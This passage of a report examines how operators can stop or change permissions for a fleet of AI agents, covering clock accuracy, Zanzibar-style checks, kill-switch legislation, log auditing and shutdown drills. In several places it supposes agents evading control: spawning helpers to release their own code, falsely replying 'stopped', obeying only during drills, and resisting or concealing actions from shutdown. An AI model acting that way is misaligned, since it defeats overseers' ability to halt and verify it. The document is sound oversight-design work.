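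The same group gave OpenFlow, a protocol for controlling network switches, a way to schedule changes. According to *Timing in Software-Defined and Centrally-Managed Networks* (2019), neither OpenFlow nor the common protocols for managing network equipment had used accurate time for this before.

Even with perfect clocks, old and new rules would sometimes mix. If all the switches in a network change at exactly noon, a packet halfway across has already passed some switches under the old rules and meets the rest under the new ones. If packets take 50 milliseconds to cross, this happens to every packet that enters in the last 50 milliseconds before noon. Code that A writes can wait days for B to release it, so a scheduled swap has the same loophole as a confirmed one. A scheduled swap also needs version marks, or enough time between the phases for B to release or reject everything A has written.

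### How Zanzibar avoids stale permissions

Google's permission system, Zanzibar, has to keep rules consistent on a much larger scale. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that it holds more than two trillion access rules for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. It keeps copies of them in dozens of data centres, and any copy may be slightly out of date.

Checking permissions against out-of-date data could cause the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a document, and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text even though he lost access before Charlie wrote it.

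Zanzibar could avoid this by checking the very latest rules every time, but that would require slow exchanges between distant data centres and would fail when they lost contact. It uses a token called a zookie instead:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, Drive asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks this against the latest rules.
2. If he may, Zanzibar returns a zookie, which contains a timestamp later than those of all the rule changes made before it.
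3. Drive stores the zookie with the new text.
4. When Bob tries to read the text, Drive sends Zanzibar the zookie, and Zanzibar checks his access against rules at least as recent as the timestamp.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so the check accounts for the removal and Bob cannot read the text. The timestamps come from Spanner, whose clock intervals ensure that a later change gets a later timestamp. Most checks can use a nearby copy of the rules, and Zanzibar answers 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

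A zookie resembles the version mark on a piece of code, but it sets a minimum version instead of an exact one. It therefore protects only new content, and Bob may still read the older text until the nearby copy of the rules is updated. An operator withdrawing a dangerous agent's permissions would need to protect older content too. Zanzibar also returns a zookie when someone changes a rule, and a service that sends this zookie with its later checks can be sure that they reflect the change. But the service has to receive the zookie first, which again takes a message.

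A system like Zanzibar could also handle the swap. The controller records the two withdrawals first and the two grants afterwards. Any check recent enough to include A's right to release then also includes the loss of its right to write. Writing code changes content, so the system checks it against the latest rules. By the time A can release anything, the system already rejects its new code. The controller doesn't need confirmations from the repository and the release service, because the database orders the changes when it records them. This works only if both services check every request with the system. If the repository reused an earlier answer, A could again hold both permissions.

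A could still release code that it wrote before the swap. Zanzibar's rules can exclude users from a group, so an operator could let any agent in the release group release a piece of code except the agent that wrote it. The author of a piece of code never changes, so if the repository records the author with the code, A cannot release its own work even while it holds both permissions, however late the messages are. A could also get around this rule by starting another agent and asking it to release the code, so the rule should treat an agent and any agents it starts as the same author. For permissions that do not concern a single piece of work, such as the exclusive right to spend a shared budget, the operator still needs to confirm the withdrawal before making the grant.

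## What an operator or auditor can truthfully claim

After a stop or a change of rules, an operator usually has to tell a regulator, a customer or the public what happened. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have begun to regulate shutdown, but they have not specified what such a statement must contain.

### What the law asks for

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes a supporter of the bill who already hoped the next Congress would advance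 it.

Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a large AI company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The draft covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would then have to preserve the model and its telemetry (automatic records of what it did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary would have to verify compliance through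 "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

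Neither text sets a time limit for the shutdown. In the American draft, "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving records, notifying users and confirming, but not to the shutdown.

Nor does either require a list of the agents that a stop must cover. Suppose a customer runs the example fleet on a model rented from an AI company. Stopping inference does not end actions already under way on the customer's machines, and the company may not know how many agents the customer has. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, although the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

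The American draft lists several kinds of evidence but sets no standard for them. It does not specify how accurate the clocks behind the telemetry must be, or how to count an agent that has not answered. The EU rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out the text, which requires the logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The EU rule does not specify clock accuracy either.

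Regulators could fill these gaps. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards, and the European Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

### Putting a thousand logs in order

An auditor who investigates a stop of the example fleet has 1,000 logs, each with times from a different clock. The obvious way to combine them is to sort all the entries by time, but this can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two of the logs contain these entries:

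| Event | Time on the agent's own clock | True time is between |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 halts | 14:00:00.000 | 13:59:59.990 and 14:00:00.010 |
| Agent 8 submits a payment | 14:00:00.015 | 14:00:00.005 and 14:00:00.025 |

The payment was logged 15 milliseconds after the halt, but the clocks may differ by up to 20 milliseconds. The payment may have come anywhere from 5 milliseconds before the halt to 35 milliseconds after it, so the auditor cannot establish which came first. With these clocks, the auditor can establish the order of two events only if their entries are more than 20 milliseconds apart.

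The logged order is still the more likely one. If the clock errors were independent, and each were equally likely to be any value up to 10 milliseconds either way, there would be about a 97% chance that the halt came first. But the accuracy limit alone does not justify those assumptions.

An auditor can use messages to work out which event came first when clock readings aren't enough. If agent 3 sent a message after it halted (its software can still do this), and agent 8 received that message before submitting the payment, then the halt came first, whatever the clocks showed. A message takes at least 20 milliseconds to arrive, so the auditor also learns that the gap between the halt and the payment was between 20 and 35 milliseconds.

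If a chain of messages led from the payment to the halt instead, the payment must have come at least 20 milliseconds before the halt. Clocks that differed by no more than 20 milliseconds could not then have shown the payment 15 milliseconds after the halt, so the auditor would know that at least one clock was less accurate than the operator claimed.

### Combining logs into one picture

To describe the whole fleet, the auditor chooses a point in each log and combines what the agents had done up to those points. Some combinations describe a state the fleet was never in. Suppose the credit agent deposits $10,000 only after the debit agent reports withdrawing it. If the auditor reads the debit agent's log up to just before the withdrawal and the credit agent's log up to just after the deposit, the money appears in one account without having left the other. This happens because the auditor stopped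 reading the debit agent's log too early, not because either agent did anything wrong.

A combination that avoids this error is called a consistent cut. *Concurrent common knowledge* (Panangaden and Taylor, 1992) defines it using Lamport's idea of one event happening before another. One event happens before another if they occur in that order on the same machine, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. A cut is consistent if it includes everything that happened before each of its events. An auditor can check this by confirming that every message recorded as received in one log is recorded as sent in another.

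In 1985, Chandy and Lamport published a method for recording a consistent cut while the machines continue to work. For a fleet, it works like this:

1. The controller records its own state and sends every agent a marker, a special message that starts the recording.
2. When an agent first receives a marker, it records its own state. It then sends a marker to every agent it can write to, before it sends anything else.
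3. The agent also records each message that arrives from another agent after it has recorded its own state but before that agent's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.

This works if the network delivers every message and keeps messages between the same two agents in the order they were sent. Anything an agent sends after recording its state then arrives after its marker, so the receiver has also recorded its own state by then. The third step also catches requests to start new agents that are still in transit. If every agent can write to every other, a recording takes about a million markers.

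Even a consistent cut may not show the fleet as it was at any one instant. Suppose agent 3 halted at 13:59:50, but the software on its machine restarted it at 14:00:00.000. Agent 8 halted at 14:00:00.015, and no messages connect the restart to that halt. A record that shows both agents halted is a consistent cut. But if the restart came before agent 8's halt, the two agents were never halted at the same time.

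Panangaden and Taylor point out that in a system without clocks, no process can tell whether a consistent cut was the system's actual state at some moment. Clocks help the auditor only if the halt and the restart are far enough apart in time. An operator avoids this problem by preventing restarts, which a confirmed stop requires anyway.

### Knowledge without a shared moment

Panangaden and Taylor use consistent cuts to define a weaker form of common knowledge that agents can attain even if message delays have no bound. Let P_i φ mean that φ is true in some consistent cut of the present run that includes agent i's current state. Everyone concurrently knows φ, written E^C φ, if each agent i knows P_i φ. Concurrent common knowledge, C^C φ, is then the greatest solution X of

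X ≡ E^C(φ ∧ X)

"Concurrent Common Knowledge: Defining Agreement for Asynchronous Systems" proves that concurrent common knowledge is exactly what agents need to act concurrently, which means acting at points in their histories that together form a consistent cut. The cut replaces the shared moment that a simultaneous action requires.

For example, suppose the controller sends all the agents version 8 of their rules. Every message between agents carries the sender's version number, and an agent still using version 7 switches to version 8 before it processes any message marked 8. The points where the agents switch then form a consistent cut. If every message eventually arrives, then when each agent switches, it knows that this cut exists and that every other agent knows the same when it switches. So it is concurrent common knowledge that every agent has version 8.

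E^C φ can hold three weeks before the last agent switches to the new rules. It does not generally imply that φ is true now, because the cut that an agent knows about may include states that other agents have not reached yet. An auditor can use the version numbers to show that no agent using the old rules processed work from an agent using the new ones, but not that all the agents had the new rules by 3 p.m.

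### Four claims

Suppose that at 13:55 the operator of the example fleet stops new agents from starting, which leaves 1,000 agents on the register. At 13:59:50, the controller sends an order to halt at 14:00:00. The hosts that run the agents report the halts, because an agent could reply falsely. By 14:05, the hosts have reported 998 halts, with times from 14:00:00.000 to 14:00:00.003 on their own clocks. Agents 613 and 871 are unaccounted for.

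**"All agents stopped at 14:00."** The time is accurate enough for most purposes, since the true times of the 998 halts lie between 13:59:59.990 and 14:00:00.013. The main problem is "all", because two agents may still be running. "Stopped" also leaves out the actions that the other 998 had already begun, which could last until just after 14:01.

**"The stop was simultaneous."** The 998 agents halted within 23 milliseconds of each other, since the recorded times differ by up to 3 milliseconds and the clocks by up to 20. The gap might have been zero, but logs from these clocks could not confirm that. Agents inside the fleet might be unable to detect a gap that small, but that does not make the claim true for an outside observer.

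**"No agent acted after the order"** is almost certainly false if it means after the controller sent the order, because the agents were supposed to keep working for ten seconds. The operator could instead claim that no agent began an action after its own halt. Each host can establish this even if its clock is wrong, provided it logs every action and halt in the order they happen. If some actions bypass the host, a missing log entry doesn't show that no action occurred. A job that an agent submitted to a cloud service at 13:59:59 could also start at 14:02, after the agent had halted.

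**"Every agent knew of the new rules."** Suppose that at 14:00 the controller had sent new rules instead of a stop order, and the same two agents had not answered. A host's confirmation can mean that the rules arrived or that the host has started to enforce them, and the operator should state which. Neither kind of confirmation shows that the language model has taken the rules into account, or that any agent knew the others had them.

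The operator could support these versions:

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "All agents stopped at 14:00" | "Host logs show that 998 of our 1,000 registered agents halted at 14:00:00, on clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds. This does not depend on any assumed message delay. Actions already begun could last another 60 seconds. Agents 613 and 871 have not answered and may be running." |
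| "The stop was simultaneous" | "Of our 1,000 registered agents, 998 halted within 23 milliseconds of each other, allowing for a 10-millisecond error in each clock and assuming no limit on message delay. Their last actions may have ended a minute apart. We do not know when, or whether, agents 613 and 871 halted." |
| "No agent acted after the order" | "Complete host logs show that 998 of our 1,000 registered agents began no action after halting at 14:00:00, on clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds. We sent the order ten seconds earlier and assumed no limit on its delay. Actions already begun could last another 60 seconds. Agents 613 and 871 have not answered and may have acted." |
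| "Every agent knew of the new rules" | "By 14:00:01, on a clock accurate to 10 milliseconds, the hosts of 998 of our 1,000 registered agents had confirmed that they were enforcing the new rules. Actions begun under the old rules could last another 60 seconds. If messages take at most 500 milliseconds, the rules also reached agents 613 and 871, but neither has confirmed enforcing them." |

Only the last of these relies on a delay limit, and only for the two silent agents.

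### How financial rules set a clock tolerance

Financial regulators have to reconstruct the order of trades from many firms' records, so they limit how wrong the firms' clocks can be. In the United States, FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization*, a rule for brokers, requires most of their clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of NIST's atomic clock. Clocks used only for manually handled orders can be off by up to a second. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2020-02* (2025) gives exchanges a tolerance of 100 microseconds.

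To put two records in order, an auditor has to double these figures:

| Clocks that two records come from | Tolerance of each clock | Gap needed to show which event came first |
|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
| The example fleet | 10 milliseconds | More than 20 milliseconds |
| US brokers, most orders | 50 milliseconds | More than 100 milliseconds |
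| US brokers, manual orders only | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |

Entries 15 milliseconds apart would therefore be enough to show the order of events at two exchanges, but not at two brokers.

A limit on clock error is useful only if everyone counts the same errors. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2016), an earlier one-second limit for US brokers included errors in the time source, transmission delay and drift in the firm's own clock. Enforcement allows for occasional faults. Under FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017), a broker may be in violation if it has a "pattern or practice" of reporting times from unsynchronised clocks without a good reason.

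The EU replaced its clock rules with Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, one of five new measures on market data listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ five Level 2 measures relating to the consolidated tape* (2025). The measures came into force on 23 November 2025, but some provisions applied only from March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Authorisation, organisational and transparency standards applicable to consolidated tape providers* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) explains that the required accuracy depends on what kind of trading a firm does and how fast its systems are. Voice trading has a different standard because few events fall within the same second and people need time to record them.

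Trading venues and their members must also be able to identify exactly where their systems apply the timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. This would matter just as much for a fleet of agents. If one host logs a halt when the order arrives, and another logs it when the agent's process ends 300 milliseconds later, their records will be 300 milliseconds apart even if their clocks are perfect.

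A rule for AI operators could combine these elements:

> Operators shall keep the clocks that record stop orders and halts within 10 milliseconds of UTC. This limit includes source error, transmission delay and drift. Operators shall also document which event each timestamp marks.

The right figure depends on the fleet. A second could be enough for agents that process invoices, while trading agents might need microseconds. Such a rule would make the records comparable but would not make any agent stop sooner.

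### Testing a stop before an emergency

Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His example is from June 2026, when the US government, concerned about the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models, used an export-control directive that took the models offline. Yet his bill, as drafted, does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. It requires verification only after a company has confirmed an emergency order, though the department could require drills in its rules.

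A drill should test each assumption behind the operator's claims, and include some faults that the operator introduces on purpose:

| Assumption | Test | Result that shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive within 500 milliseconds | Send them by the usual route at the busiest time of day | An order takes 700 milliseconds |
| Clocks are accurate to 10 milliseconds | Compare them with an independent time source | A clock is off by 12 milliseconds |
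| The operator can find unregistered agents | Have a separate team start a harmless one | The operator does not find it |
| Actions end within 60 seconds | Begin test payments just before the stop | A payment arrives 70 seconds after the halt |
| The controller notices silent agents | Block the reports on ten agents | The controller reports a complete stop |
| False replies do not count | Have a test agent reply "stopped" and carry on | The controller counts it as halted |
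| Halted agents stay halted | Send them work before releasing them | An agent starts the work |

Someone other than the operator should keep a separate record, for example at the account that receives the test payments. Otherwise a fault in the controller could affect both the stop and the evidence for it. The operator can test small groups often but should sometimes stop the whole fleet, because 1,000 hosts reporting at once may overload a controller that easily handles 50.

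A drill is better at disproving assumptions than at proving them. One order that takes 700 milliseconds disproves the 500-millisecond limit. If all 1,000 orders arrive in time and their delays are independent, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three orders in 1,000 are late. But orders in the same drill share network conditions. If the main danger is congestion that delays them all, a year of monthly drills provides only 12 observations. Even if all 12 drills succeed, the operator can conclude with the same confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 22%.

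The next real stop may also differ from every drill. The agents may be flooding the network themselves, or may have started other agents in places the operator's search does not cover. An agent that recognises drills might obey only during them. A software update the day after a drill can invalidate its results, so the operator should state when the last drill took place and what has changed since.

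The US bill might discourage operators from sharing what they learn. A company would have to report within 15 days if its system interfered with a shutdown order or concealed its actions from a shutdown mechanism. But the duty excludes structured testing, which would probably include drills, so the company might not have to report an agent that resisted shutdown during a drill.

### The case for simpler claims

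Supporters of the bill describe its aim in much plainer language. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling for "a reliable off switch". It also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down.

There are good reasons to keep public claims short. Few people will read a paragraph about clock errors, and in an emergency even experts may not have time for it. Qualifications can also help an operator avoid responsibility, because a statement full of conditions may be true whatever happened. "All our agents have stopped" is easy to check and embarrassing if false. And if the agents halted within 23 milliseconds of each other, objecting that they didn't stop simultaneously seems pedantic.

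But the milliseconds are the easiest part to leave out. The important facts are that two agents have not answered and that some actions continued for a minute, and the operator can state both briefly:

> We have stopped 998 of our 1,000 agents and are still trying to reach the other two. Some actions already under way took another minute to finish.

This is about as easy to understand as "all our agents have stopped", and a bank or hospital reading it would know that it may still need to protect itself. The operator can round the figures as long as the claim doesn't become stronger than the evidence. It can say "within a second" for 23 milliseconds, but not "all" for 998 out of 1,000. Auditors and regulators still need the full version, with the clock error and the delay limit, to check whether the short one is true.

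Operators will be more willing to mention the two missing agents if doing so does not leave them worse off than falsely claiming "all". The draft bill would partly address this by requiring the Secretary, when setting a penalty, to consider whether the company had made good-faith efforts to comply and had disclosed the violation voluntarily.
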